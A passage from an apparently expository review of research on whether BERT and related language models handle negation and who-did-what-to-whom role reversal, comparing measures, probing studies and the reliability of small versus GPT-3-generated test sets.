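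$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kassner and Schütze compared how models rank candidate words for a sentence and for its negated version. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In most cases it was above .85, which they took as a sign that the models poorly distinguish positive from negative sentences.

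But a high correlation is weak evidence on its own. Most of the 21,000 words are hopeless answers to both sentences, and they can keep roughly the same order whatever happens at the top. Suppose that adding "not" moved the false answer from first place to the very last and left the order of all the other words alone. The false word would move by $n - 1$ places and each of the others by one, so that

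$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{n+1}$$

In a ranking of 21,000 words, a model could move the false answer from first place to last and still have an almost perfect correlation of about .9997.

One of the paper's reviewers also asked whether the correlation was a reliable measure, since it tended to be high. In response, Kassner and Schütze ran a control. They paired each sentence that BERT-large completed correctly, such as one about Einstein's birthplace, with another that had the same template but a different answer, such as one about Newton's. They then computed the correlation between BERT's rankings for the two sentences. These correlations were generally lower than those between a sentence and its own negation (p < .01), so changing the subject changed the rankings more than adding "not" did. The exceptions were dates of birth and the one-to-one relations in T-REx.

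The control partly addresses the objection by showing that sharing a template doesn't guarantee an equally high correlation between two sentences, and that adding "not" usually has less effect than changing the subject. It can't show how much effect "not" should have. A new subject with a different answer requires a new first answer, perhaps from another country, whereas a negation strictly requires only that the false answer no longer come first. The first answers are therefore better evidence of failure than the correlation.

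### The results by source

The table gives BERT-large's results. The accuracy column comes from Petroni and colleagues and shows how often BERT's first answer to the original sentence was correct.

| Source | Negated sentences | Accuracy on the originals | Rank correlation | Same first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, place of birth | 2,937 | 16.1% | .883 | 20.1% |
| Google-RE, date of birth | 1,825 | 1.4% | .568 | 0.3% |
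| Google-RE, place of death | 765 | 14.0% | .870 | 13.2% |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 74.5% | .472 | 22.7% |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 34.2% | .848 | 45.0% |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 24.3% | .889 | 54.2% |
| ConceptNet | 2,996 | 19.2% | .886 | 31.3% |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4% | .865 | 41.9% |

(The accuracy for ConceptNet covers all 11,458 original sentences, and Kassner and Schütze slightly reworded the templates for places in Google-RE.)

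In a one-to-one relation, such as a country and its capital, each subject has one object, which no other subject shares. In a many-to-one relation, many subjects can share an object, as when many people have the same native language. In a many-to-many relation, a subject can also have several objects, as when a country has diplomatic relations with several others.

The correlations suggest that "not" makes little difference, but the results in the last column are more mixed. BERT-large changed its first answer in more than half of the pairs from every source except the many-to-many relations. In the many-to-one pairs, it repeated its first answer 45 per cent of the time, while an older model, the version of ELMo trained on more text, did so 89.4 per cent of the time. Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT handled negation better than the other models they tested, but still badly.

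A change of answer can be a good or bad sign. For dates of birth, one of the two outliers, BERT-large almost never repeated its first answer after "not" was added, but this low overlap is no evidence that it handled "not" correctly. The template, "X (not born in ___)", rarely occurs in ordinary text, and the predictions were often nonsensical. BERT-large also got only 1.4 per cent of these dates right without the negation, so it had hardly any correct answers to change.

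The one-to-one relations are different, because BERT-large completed 74.5 per cent of the original sentences correctly. It predicts cities after "The capital of X is", but after "The capital of X is not" its most probable words include "listed", "known" and "mentioned". Kassner and Schütze count this as one of the few cases in which a model answered as people would, since people seldom write that some city is not a country's capital. Adding "not" does change BERT's answer here, but the new words begin a different kind of statement, so BERT can avoid the false city without working out that it has become wrong.

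In *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini et al., 2021), BERT-base completes "The majority of the amazon forest is in ___" with "Brazil". When "in" is changed to "not in", the answer becomes "cultivation". "Not in cultivation" is reasonable English, so the new answer may reflect common phrasing more than geography.

### "Birds cannot fly"

Kassner and Schütze's best-known example is a pair from ConceptNet. For "Birds can ___", BERT-large's top three words were "fly", "sing" and "talk", with log probabilities of −0.5, −2.3 and −2.8. For "Birds cannot ___", they were "fly" (−0.3), "sing" (−3.6) and "speak" (−4.1). If these are natural logarithms, adding the negation raised the probability of "fly", now a false answer, from about .61 to .74 and lowered that of "sing" from .10 to .03.

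Some of their other examples went the same way, but not all of them:

| Original sentence | First answer | First answer after negation |
|---|---|---|
| A beagle is a type of ___ | dog (−0.1) | dog (−0.2) |
| Platonism is named after ___ | Plato (−1.5) | Plato (−0.24) |
| Quran is a ___ text | religious (−1.0) | religious (−1.1) |
| Lexus is owned by ___ | Toyota (−1.4) | Ferrari (−1.0) |
| Isaac's chains are made out of ___ | silver (−1.9) | iron (−1.2) |

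BERT clearly succeeds on the Lexus sentence. "Toyota" disappears from its top three predictions, and the new words, "Ferrari", "Fiat" and "BMW", all make the negated sentence true. BERT fails on the Platonism sentence even more clearly than on the one about birds, since the probability of "Plato" rises from about .22 to .79.

The first answer tended to have a somewhat lower probability in negated sentences, but Kassner and Schütze found no cut-off that would separate BERT's good answers from its bad ones across sentences. The test itself gives a model no way to decline to answer. In their examples, BERT gives "dog" a probability of about .82 in the false sentence "A beagle is not a type of dog", but gives "Toyota" only about .25 in the true sentence "Lexus is owned by Toyota". Any cut-off high enough to reject the first would also reject the second.

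Putting "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___" had a much larger effect than adding "not". In Kassner and Schütze's test, BERT-large's first answer became "talk" (−0.2), and "fly" fell to −2.5. They added similar distractions to 146 ConceptNet sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, using wrong answers that the model had ranked highly. BERT-large then got 82.9 per cent of the sentences wrong. A candidate for the blank can therefore displace the right answer even when it has no logical bearing on the sentence, whereas adding "not" often leaves BERT's answer unchanged even though it makes that answer false. This fits Kassner and Schütze's view that BERT mostly fills the blank with words that often occur with the subject.

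### What each measure counts as a failure

Ettinger used much the same method as Kassner and Schütze. Both studies added a negation to sentences, kept the other words the same, and tested BERT without further training. Both found that a word closely associated with the subject often stays at or near the top of BERT's predictions when the negation makes it false. Ettinger's version of BERT ignores capital letters, while Kassner and Schütze's LAMA tests use models that distinguish them, so the problem is not confined to one trained network.

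Completion sensitivity compares a true word with a false one but leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, including the model's top answer. Rank correlation and the overlap of top answers cover those other words, but neither measures whether an answer is true.

*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) reports that adding "not" changed BERT-large's first answer in 33.3 per cent of Ettinger's 18 simple sentence pairs (six pairs) and BERT-base's in 16.7 per cent (three pairs). The robin pair is one of BERT-large's six changes. But completion sensitivity was zero for both models.

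Overlap can also make a model look worse than it is. Petroni and colleagues report that BERT-large, given a sentence about the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who came from Florence, ranked "Rome" first and "Florence" just behind it. If BERT gave "Rome" again after "was not born in", the overlap measure would count this as a failure to register the negation, even though the negated sentence would be true. Lialin and colleagues found an actual case in one version of ALBERT, which predicted "vegetable" for both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a". The answer did not change, but it was true in the negated sentence.

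Hosseini and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the negated sentences for which the model's first answer is the word that was correct in the original. For BERT-large, this error rate was 22.97 per cent on T-REx, 7.95 per cent on SQuAD, 4.13 per cent on Google-RE and 1.67 per cent on ConceptNet. These rates are much lower than most of the overlaps, but in the same experiments BERT's first answer was correct for only 30.76 per cent of the original T-REx sentences and 10.93 per cent of the Google-RE ones. Adding "not" thus reduced the frequency of the listed answer by only about a quarter on T-REx and by about three-fifths on Google-RE. The T-REx rate may still understate the errors, because many relations in T-REx have several correct objects and the rate counts only the one in the test item.

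## Does BERT register who did what to whom?

When two nouns in a sentence swap roles, BERT usually lowers the probability of a verb that no longer fits. But the drop is often tiny, and the verb can remain BERT's top prediction, so BERT's score depends heavily on the measure used.

### The waitress and the customer

Ettinger's role-reversal set, ROLE-88, comes from the experiment in which Chow and colleagues found that swapping two nouns left people's N400s almost unchanged. Of the 60 pairs of contexts they supplied, Ettinger kept the 44 pairs (88 contexts) whose expected words were single tokens. In the pair about the waitress and the customer, "served" fits only the context in which the waitress acts on the customer. To predict it in the right context, a model must use both the word order, which shows who is acting on whom, and knowledge of what waitresses usually do to customers.

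The table gives completion sensitivity for the 44 pairs, with and without the stricter .01 threshold, and accuracy for the 88 contexts. The counts follow from Ettinger's percentages:

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Verb more probable with the right roles | 75.0% (33 of 44) | 86.4% (38 of 44) |
| Verb more probable by over .01 | 31.8% (14 of 44) | 43.2% (19 of 44) |
| People's top answer in first place | 14.8% (13 of 88) | 13.6% (12 of 88) |
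| People's top answer among the top five | 27.3% (24 of 88) | 37.5% (33 of 88) |

A model that ignored word order would give "served" the same probability in both contexts. A model that favoured one order or the other at random would get 33 or more pairs right less than once in a thousand tries. BERT is therefore sensitive to role reversal, but only weakly.

The second row is the reason for calling it weak. Human cloze probabilities differ by .233 on average between the right roles and the wrong ones, so .01 is a generous threshold, and both sizes of BERT miss it in most pairs. However, an absolute threshold is harder to meet for improbable words. A verb whose probability falls from .009 to .001 fails, even though it has become nine times less likely, while one that falls from .50 to .48 passes. BERT also tends to spread its probability over more words than people do in their answers. BERT-large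 preferred the right order by .01 or less in 19 pairs, and some of these may involve large proportional changes, but Ettinger does not report the proportions.

Accuracy is low partly because people often disagree about how to finish the sentences. Where the most popular answer had a cloze probability of at most .17, BERT-large included it in its top five words 28 per cent of the time. The figure rose to only 52.9 per cent in the easiest contexts, where at least a third of people agreed on an answer. Since BERT usually favours the right order, Ettinger doubts that the low accuracy comes from an inability to tell word orders apart. She attributes it to weak knowledge of events, or of what the roles imply.

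A model could tell the two orders apart more simply, though, without representing anybody as an agent. In every pair that Ettinger prints, the agent is the noun nearer to the blank, so a model that gave more weight to the nearer noun would favour "served" after "the waitress had". Passive sentences, in which the agent can come first or last, would help to separate these explanations, but the printed pairs include none. The set is also small, and Shivagunde and colleagues later extended it to the much larger ROLE-1500.

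### "Served" stays in first place

Ettinger prints BERT's five most probable words for two of the pairs:

| End of the context | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| which customer the waitress had ___ | served, hired, brought, been, taken | served, been, delivered, mentioned, brought |
| which waitress the customer had ___ | served, been, chosen, ordered, hired | served, chosen, called, ordered, been |
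| which girl the bear had ___ | taken, killed, attacked, bitten, picked | attacked, killed, eaten, taken, targeted |
| which bear the girl had ___ | taken, killed, fallen, bitten, jumped | taken, left, entered, found, chosen |

"Served" comes first in all four restaurant lists, although customers rarely serve waitresses. But reversing the roles lowers its probability by .37 in BERT-base and by .6 in BERT-large. Since a probability can't exceed 1, BERT-large must have given "served" at least about .6 with the usual roles and at most about .4 with the roles reversed. For this pair, both drops are well above the average human difference of .233. The answer-change rate would still show no effect, because the first answer stays the same.

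The two sizes of BERT differ more on the example of the girl and the bear. BERT-base still predicts "killed" and "bitten" when the girl becomes the agent. BERT-large drops "attacked", "killed" and "eaten", as one would hope, but its replacements are poor. "Which bear the girl had entered" is grammatical but makes no sense. BERT-base also predicts "fallen", which makes the clause ungrammatical.

Ettinger scored role reversal and negation differently. BERT passes the role test if a verb becomes less probable when it stops fitting, but it passes the negation test only if a true word is more probable than a false one in a single context, which is harder. By the negation standard, BERT would fail on the reversed restaurant sentence, because "served" remains more probable than any suitable verb. It would pass on some negated sentences if they were scored like the role test. In Kassner and Schütze's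 beagle example, "not" lowered the probability of "dog" from about .90 to .82, a fall well over .01. It would still fail on others, such as "Birds cannot", where "fly" became more probable. The contrast between zero per cent on simple negation and 86.4 per cent on role reversal partly reflects this difference in scoring, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### Taking the nouns away

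To find out how much BERT relied on each noun, Ettinger replaced one or both with words that carry little information. "Which customer the waitress had" became "which one the waitress had" when she removed the patient, "which customer the other had" when she removed the agent, and "which one the other had" when she removed both. The table shows top-five accuracy:

| | Original | Patient replaced | Agent replaced | Both replaced |
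|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27.3% | 26.1% | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| BERT-large | 37.5% | 18.2% | 21.6% | 14.8% |

Removing one noun barely lowers BERT-base's accuracy. BERT-large loses about half of its accuracy when the patient is removed and over two-fifths when the agent is removed. Ettinger infers that BERT-base relies mainly on one noun or the other, while BERT-large uses the two together more heavily. This fits with BERT-large's higher completion sensitivity and its better lists for the girl and the bear.

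Removing both nouns makes the two contexts in a pair identical, so neither model has any information about roles. BERT-base still keeps two-thirds of its original accuracy, and BERT-large keeps two-fifths. The opening of the sentence ("the restaurant owner forgot") remains and may suggest a verb, and common verbs such as "taken" fit many events. Some of the accuracy in the original test therefore doesn't depend on who did what to whom.

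A model could also use both nouns without using their roles. The bag-of-arguments mechanism that Chow and colleagues proposed for people's early predictions ignores which noun is the agent, but it would also predict less accurately if it lost either noun. The replacement test shows which words BERT-large draws on. Evidence that it uses their order has to come from the comparison between the two contexts.

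### Three ways to make a verb wrong

A small drop in probability is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The surprisal tests that Lee and colleagues ran on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 supply a comparison, because they include two other kinds of change besides the role swap:

| Change | Items | Plausible | Implausible | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | the order of two nouns |
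| Replaced argument | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | one noun |
| Changed verb form | 96 | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring | the verb |

A difference in surprisal depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{plausible}}}{p_{\text{implausible}}}$$

A fall in probability from .009 to .001 raises surprisal by about 3.2 bits, while a fall from .50 to .48 raises it by less than 0.1. This measure avoids the problem with Ettinger's absolute threshold, but swapping the nouns still had the smallest effect of the three changes, and changing the verb form had the largest.

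Lee and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the models rely more on specific words than on structure. The models did better when the implausible version contained a new word, either a different noun or a different verb form, than when it only reordered the same words. If a model first identified the roles and then checked them against the verb, swapped arguments and changed verb forms would be about equally difficult, because both put a noun in a role that doesn't suit the verb.

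The verb forms may be an especially easy cue. The test compares "devoured" with "devouring", so any general preference for one form over the other affects the result. In the printed example, one sentence also continues "devoured with gusto" and the other "devouring by the kids". BERT and RoBERTa read the text on both sides of a word, and grammar alone requires "devoured" in "The hearty meal was ___ by the kids". The size of this effect is therefore weak evidence for or against the models registering roles.

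Although the models rely on words, the larger ones must also use other information, because they distinguished between the swapped sentences, which contain the same words.

### Losing the information on the way to the answer

Surprisal is calculated from a network's final probabilities, but the network might contain information about roles that has little effect on them. To look for such information, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier at every layer to tell from the verb's vector whether the verb was plausible in its sentence. They kept both versions of each item together, in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a sentence it had seen with the opposite answer.

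They ran this test on four models. For the changed verb forms, all four reached the ceiling, but a classifier can do that by detecting "-ing", without any information about who ate whom. For the swapped and the replaced nouns, the approximate results were:

| Model | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | little better than chance |
| GPT-2 medium | 70% |
| BERT-large | 70% |
| RoBERTa-large | 80–90% |

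Accuracy in the larger models rose through the layers, particularly in the middle ones. Overall accuracy was about the same for swapped nouns as for replaced ones, although swapping had produced a smaller difference in surprisal. So the vectors for the verb may hold nearly as much information about a role swap as about a change of noun, while the final probabilities reflect the swap less.

RoBERTa-large seems to lose some of the information in its last layers, over which accuracy on swapped nouns fell from about 90 to about 70 per cent. One plausible reason is that these layers prepare the prediction of a particular word, and distinguishing suitable from unsuitable verbs may not help much with that. Lee and colleagues say only that the information may become partly lost.

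Their third experiment asked whether the models confuse the two nouns in the first place. All these models are transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads. For every word, a head assigns weights to the words it can draw on, and these weights determine how much each of them contributes to the word's new vector. Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-large, the worst and best performers in the earlier experiments, and in each model picked the head that gave the most weight from the verb to its subject:

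| Model and sentences | Weight on the subject | Weight on the object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, plausible | .53 | .18 |
| GPT-2 small, roles swapped | .53 | .19 |
| RoBERTa-large, plausible | .68 | .06 |
| RoBERTa-large, roles swapped | .70 | .05 |

In both models, the head favours the subject just as strongly when the waitress and the customer trade places. Even GPT-2 small, which showed no clear sensitivity in the other two experiments, has a head that does this. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models probably don't mix up the nouns. The difficulty would then lie in the next step, combining a verb with a particular agent and patient and representing the result as likely or unlikely.

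The attention weights support this explanation only weakly, though it agrees with Ettinger's reading of ROLE-88. Lee and colleagues selected each head because it gave the subject a large weight, so the large average is partly a result of that selection. The subject is also next to the verb in the swapped sentences, with the object further back, so a head that gave the most weight to the nearest noun would produce similar figures. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method is correlational and can't show that the head affects the model's predictions, and they did not run this analysis on BERT.

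### Laptops don't buy teachers

Other tests have given more favourable results. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, asked whether a model gives a plausible sentence a higher score than the same sentence with its nouns swapped. For BERT and RoBERTa, they masked each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_i \log p(w_i \mid \text{the rest of } s)$$

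(For a word made of several tokens, they also hid the later pieces of that word, because otherwise the end of a word makes its beginning too easy to guess.)

Their main set has 128 pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", in which one participant is animate, meaning a living being, and the other is not. In another 129 pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", both are animate. The table shows how often each model, or the average human rating, favoured the plausible sentence:

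| | One participant animate | Both animate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | .95 |
| BERT-large | .95 | .77 |
| RoBERTa-large | .98 | .78 |
| GPT-2 XL | .95 | .74 |
| GPT-J | .93 | .75 |
| MPT-30B | .97 | .84 |

(GPT-J and MPT-30B are later left-to-right models, with 6 billion and 30 billion parameters.)

BERT almost matches people in the first column, but that column is a poor test of roles. Verbs like "buy" need an animate agent, so a model could reject "The laptop bought the teacher" after learning only that living things tend to come before such verbs and inanimate objects after them. That rule requires some sensitivity to word order, but no specific knowledge of teachers or laptops and no general grasp of who did what. A small recurrent network trained on only a million words scored .80 on these pairs but no better than chance when both participants were animate, which suggests that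 a rough rule can be enough to score well on the first column.

Lee and colleagues raise this objection to the results, and it is a good one, but they overstate it when they say the models succeed only if one participant is animate and the other isn't. BERT scored .77 on the nanny and the boy, well above the .5 expected from guessing, and animacy can't explain this because both are animate. The score is also close to Ettinger's results, which came from pairs of animate participants too.

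The gap between the columns reflects whether the swapped event is impossible or merely unlikely, as well as whether both participants are animate. Most swaps involving an object such as a laptop describe something impossible, while a boy could tutor a nanny. To separate the two factors, Kauf and colleagues used another set with animate agents and inanimate patients in which the worse sentence was only unlikely, such as "The actor won the battle" instead of "The actor won the award". BERT scored .86 on this set, and people scored .99. On 38 further swaps between two animate participants, where people found the right answer easy ("The cop arrested the criminal"), BERT scored .89.

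They suggest that the training text makes unlikely events harder to recognise, because people write about surprising events disproportionately often and rarely report ordinary ones. Impossible events, by contrast, hardly appear at all. Some errors don't seem to be about roles. The printed mistakes include a dentist assisting an orderly, where human ratings also went against the intended answer. Other errors are harder to excuse. Only one of the five models preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee" to its reverse, although people's ratings clearly favoured it.

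BERT's preference for the plausible sentences is less impressive in size than in direction, as it was on ROLE-88. Over the pairs with two animate participants, BERT's scores for the plausible sentences and their swapped versions had a correlation of .95, so its scores depend far more on which words a sentence contains than on who did what. The same correlation in human plausibility ratings was slightly negative and not significant. In a statistical model that put everything on a common scale, swapping two animate participants lowered the human ratings by .38 and BERT's scores by .04. These figures needn't be equal, since the human raters judged plausibility directly and BERT predicted words, but the effect of a role swap on BERT's scores is still small.

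The .95 correlation also weakens one of the arguments in BERT's favour. BERT's scores for active sentences and their passive versions correlated at .93, and Kauf and colleagues take such figures as evidence that the models retain information about roles when the grammar changes. But BERT's scores for sentences with opposite roles correlate just as strongly, so this agreement may come largely from the shared words. The models also distinguished plausible from implausible sentences about as well in the passive as in the active, which is better evidence because a rule that the first noun is the agent would fail on passive sentences.

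### Subjects, objects and onions

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tested whether BERT-base and GPT-2 represent a more basic distinction, between the subject of a clause and its object. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to tell from a noun's vector whether the noun was a subject or an object. The training data were the vectors of 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences.

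In ordinary sentences, nouns like "chef" and "onion" are enough to suggest who chopped what, so a high average score may reflect only the meanings of the nouns. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore separated the nouns that appeared in their expected role from those that didn't. They determined each noun's expected role by applying another classifier to its starting vector, before BERT had added any context.

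For nouns in their expected roles, accuracy was high from the first layer. For nouns in unexpected roles, the early layers mostly reflected the noun's usual role, and the correct one emerged gradually through the first half of the network. An average over all nouns would have hidden this gradual change, because expected roles are much more common.

They then swapped subjects and objects automatically, producing sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". One sentence from their sample was "A hand raises her girl". In the later layers, the classifiers identified the subject and object of both the original and the swapped sentences with high accuracy. BERT represented the same noun differently depending on its position, even when the surrounding words were the same.

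As with ROLE-88, position alone might explain this result. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by scrambling sentences so that no word moved more than two places, which roughly preserves each noun's position. Classifiers trained and tested on the scrambled sentences did little better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles. BERT's later layers must therefore contain more precise information than a noun's approximate position.

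Lee and colleagues object that automatic swaps of natural text don't control for animacy or word frequency, so the classifiers may still be picking up properties of the nouns. Animacy could make some sentences easier than others, but it can't by itself explain why the classification of the same noun reverses when the noun moves, because moving a noun doesn't change its animacy. The objection is stronger against the laptop sentences than against these.

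The result is limited because a classifier can identify "onion" as the subject of "chopped" even if the network doesn't treat the event as unlikely, and ROLE-88 depends on how likely the event is. A subject also isn't always an agent. In "The chef was chopped by the onion", the chef is the subject but also the patient. Together with BERT's scores on ROLE-88, the classifiers suggest that BERT does fairly well at the grammatical part of the task and less well at using that grammar to predict a verb.

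### Larger models and newer tests

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested directly whether models distinguish agents from patients. They used sentences that are equally plausible when the two are swapped, such as "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", so knowledge of typical events doesn't help to tell them apart. They compared BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 with two left-to-right models from 2023, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion).

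Their first experiment measured how similar a network's vectors were for different versions of 94 sentences:

| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Who saved whom | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different |
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same |

In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one was. When 117 people rated the similarity of such sentences, they rated the passive one as closer. Grammar thus influenced the models' overall representation of a sentence more than roles did, while people's judgements depended more on roles.

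The models could still have had information about roles, because a few units in a vector could carry it while the rest responded to the grammar. In the second experiment, Denning and colleagues searched for such units. They wrote 12 grammatical variants of sentences like "The man gave the woman the milk", including "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", each with a version in which the man and woman changed places. With 50 sets of nouns and verbs, this made 1,200 sentences. They trained classifiers on ten of the variants to tell whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones, then tested them on the other two, so a trick such as "look for the word *by*" would not carry over.

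The vectors gave the classifiers little information about who did what to whom. Most results were below .6, where guessing would give .5. The best result, from the fifth layer of GPT-2, was between .59 and .67, but scores for that layer ranged from .32 to .995 depending on which variants were in the test. Llama 2 and Persimmon did no better, despite being about 60 times larger.

Denning and colleagues got a very different result when they ran the same test on all 144 of BERT's attention heads. One head, in the eleventh of the model's 12 layers, reached .79. In most of the 12 variants, its attention from the verb was stronger to the agent than to the patient, whether the agent came first, last or in between. This answers the objection that the agent is always the nearest noun, which ROLE-88 and the attention analysis by Lee and colleagues left open. As a rough human comparison, Denning and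 colleagues found that 70.3 per cent of participants rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with reversed ones. That figure isn't really an accuracy, since the participants weren't asked or trained to identify roles.

At least one attention head in BERT-base tracks who did what to whom across different kinds of sentence, but this information has only a faint effect on the vector that represents the whole sentence. Denning and colleagues leave for future work whether it affects the word BERT puts in a blank. Testing this would require interfering with the head and seeing whether the predictions changed.

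Denning and colleagues' weak results for vectors don't necessarily contradict those of Papadimitriou and colleagues, because the two studies tested different vectors. Denning and colleagues mainly used simple linear classifiers on a single vector representing the sentence, which for BERT was the one at the CLS marker. Papadimitriou and colleagues used a slightly more powerful classifier on the vectors of the nouns, and tested only for subjects and objects. A noun's own vector could easily record its role even if the CLS vector did not.

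The evidence on model size is mixed for a similar reason. Kauf and colleagues tested seven left-to-right models and found that scores for pairs with two animate participants rose steadily with size, up to .84 for MPT-30B. Larger models may encode more information about who normally tutors whom, which helps with those pairs but not with the lawyer and the author.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines very small models, with 0.4 million to 56.7 million parameters in their transformer layers. In plots of their final-layer activity, agents form a partial cluster even in the smallest model, while patients and other roles overlap. The plots are two-dimensional and show only part of the variation (14.8 per cent in a model with 3.2 million parameters), so roles that overlap there could still be separate in the full vectors.

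None of these tests settles how the leading systems of 2026 handle role reversal. Llama 2 and Persimmon are three years old, and Denning and colleagues deliberately used versions trained only to predict words. They excluded models further trained on human feedback, which they suggest may process roles differently. Kauf and colleagues mention an early result in which the chat system ChatGPT-3.5, like people, sometimes gave an implausible sentence a plausible reading that its word order didn't support.

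## Do the results hold on larger test sets?

Ettinger tested negation with 18 pairs of simple sentences and role reversal with 44 pairs of contexts. Shivagunde and colleagues built sets of about 750 pairs each. Negation changed BERT's first answer more often on the new sentences than on Ettinger's. They concluded that small test sets may have skewed the earlier findings. But they used a different measure from Ettinger's, and the new sets also have flaws.

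### What small test sets can show

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference, and researchers often treat 80 per cent as the minimum. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) imagine two dialogue systems, one of which 65 per cent of people prefer. A sample of 100 people would show a significant preference more than 80 per cent of the time, but a sample of 25 would do so only about 30 per cent of the time.

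To compare two models on the same items, researchers commonly use McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first model alone is right on $b$ items and the second alone is right on $c$, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the .05 level. On ROLE-88, RoBERTa-large had the expected verb among its top five words in 49 of the 88 contexts, and ALBERT-v2-xxlarge had it in 44. If RoBERTa-large succeeded everywhere that ALBERT did and in five more contexts, the value would be 25/5 = 5, which is significant. If RoBERTa-large alone succeeded in 12 contexts and ALBERT alone in 7, the value would be 25/19, or about 1.3, which is not significant.

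Card and colleagues estimate power by simulating many test sets with an assumed difference between the models and an assumed rate of agreement. If one model is 2 percentage points better than another and they agree on 90 per cent of items, a test with 500 items has a power of about .25, and one with 2,000 items has nearly .80. With 500 items, the differences that reached significance would average 1.9 times the true difference.

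Shivagunde and colleagues applied this method to the two best models on each of the original sets. They estimated a power of .26 for ROLE-88 and .01 for the simple negation set. These figures are rough because they appear to have calculated power from the results of the same experiment, which Card and colleagues advise against. The .01 also reflects a ceiling, since BERT-base, BERT-large and ALBERT-v2-xxlarge all scored 100 per cent. More sentences as easy as these would not have separated the models.

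Both estimates concern top-five accuracy, which for negation means accuracy on the *affirmative* sentences. They cast doubt on any claim that one leading model is better than another, but not on Ettinger's finding that BERT favoured the true word in 0 of 18 negated sentences. If BERT's real rate were 10 per cent, a two-sided binomial test on 18 sentences would distinguish it from guessing about 97 per cent of the time at the .05 level. The same 18 pairs can therefore have very low power to rank two good models but high power to detect a model that nearly always fails.

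Another weakness of rankings on these sets is that they can change with the metric. In the rerun by Lialin and colleagues, RoBERTa-large beat BERT-large on ROLE-88 by top-five accuracy (55.7 against 37.5 per cent) but scored much lower on completion sensitivity (56.8 against 86.4 per cent). Its scores on Ettinger's common-sense set are even harder to reconcile. RoBERTa-large had the expected word, such as "lipstick", among its top five in 82.4 per cent of the items, but ranked it above both unsuitable words, such as "mascara" and "bracelet", in only 29.4 per cent. Both figures can be right only if an unsuitable word ranked above the expected one, within the top five, in at least half of the items.

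A scoring error seems more likely. RoBERTa's vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a preceding space, so a program that looked up the wrong entry would produce poor comparisons. Lialin and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Their BERT figures match Ettinger's, but RoBERTa's completion sensitivities, including its 33.3 per cent on simple negated sentences, need independent confirmation.

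### How GPT-3 and templates supplied the new sentences

Shivagunde and colleagues extended the simple negation set in two ways. First, they took categories and their members from lists that psychologists published in 1969 and put them into the template "A/An X is a/an Y". They paired each sentence with a negated one that named a different category, which gave them 770 pairs. They also tried WordNet, a database of word meanings, as a source, but its category hierarchies needed too much careful editing.

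For the second, they used GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). Each prompt contained an instruction and four randomly chosen examples, such as "A robin is a bird, A robin is not a tree". They generated 12,000 sentences and rejected 87.5 per cent by hand, mostly because they were duplicates, which left 750 pairs.

They also used GPT-3 to make ROLE-1500, generating 4,700 sentences and discarding 68 per cent. Duplicates made up 32.5 per cent of the output, and another 7.4 per cent made no sense or reversed the roles wrongly, as in "The camper reported which book the girl had eaten". The remaining 1,500 sentences form 750 pairs.

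Using GPT-3 was cheap, at about $25 to $35 per set, and its negation sentences had 63 different final words, compared with 23 from the template. However, both negation sets (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) contain some odd sentences. The GPT-3 set, *NEG 1500 SIMP GEN*, includes "A mice is a rodent" and "A table is a furniture". The template set, *NEG 1500 SIMP TEMP*, includes "A cadmium is a metal" and "An uncle is not a furniture". The sample prompt for the role sentences also contains "The doctor treated which patient the nurse had examined", which is not normal English.

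### Why accuracy fell

Shivagunde and colleagues tested 22 models on the new sets. The table gives top-five accuracy for four of them, with the negation sets scored on affirmative sentences only:

| | ROLE-88 | ROLE-1500 | Simple set, original | Simple set, template | Simple set, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27.3% | 20.3% | 100% | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| BERT-large | 37.5% | 21.5% | 100% | 65.1% | 53.8% |
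| RoBERTa-large | 55.7% | 26.1% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3 | 44.4% | 24.6% | 94.4% | 65.9% | 63.3% |

All four models did worse on the new sets, and their ranking changed. RoBERTa-large led all 22 models on ROLE-88, but ALBERT-v2-xxlarge overtook it on ROLE-1500, scoring 29 per cent. On the simple sets, GPT-3 moved ahead of BERT.

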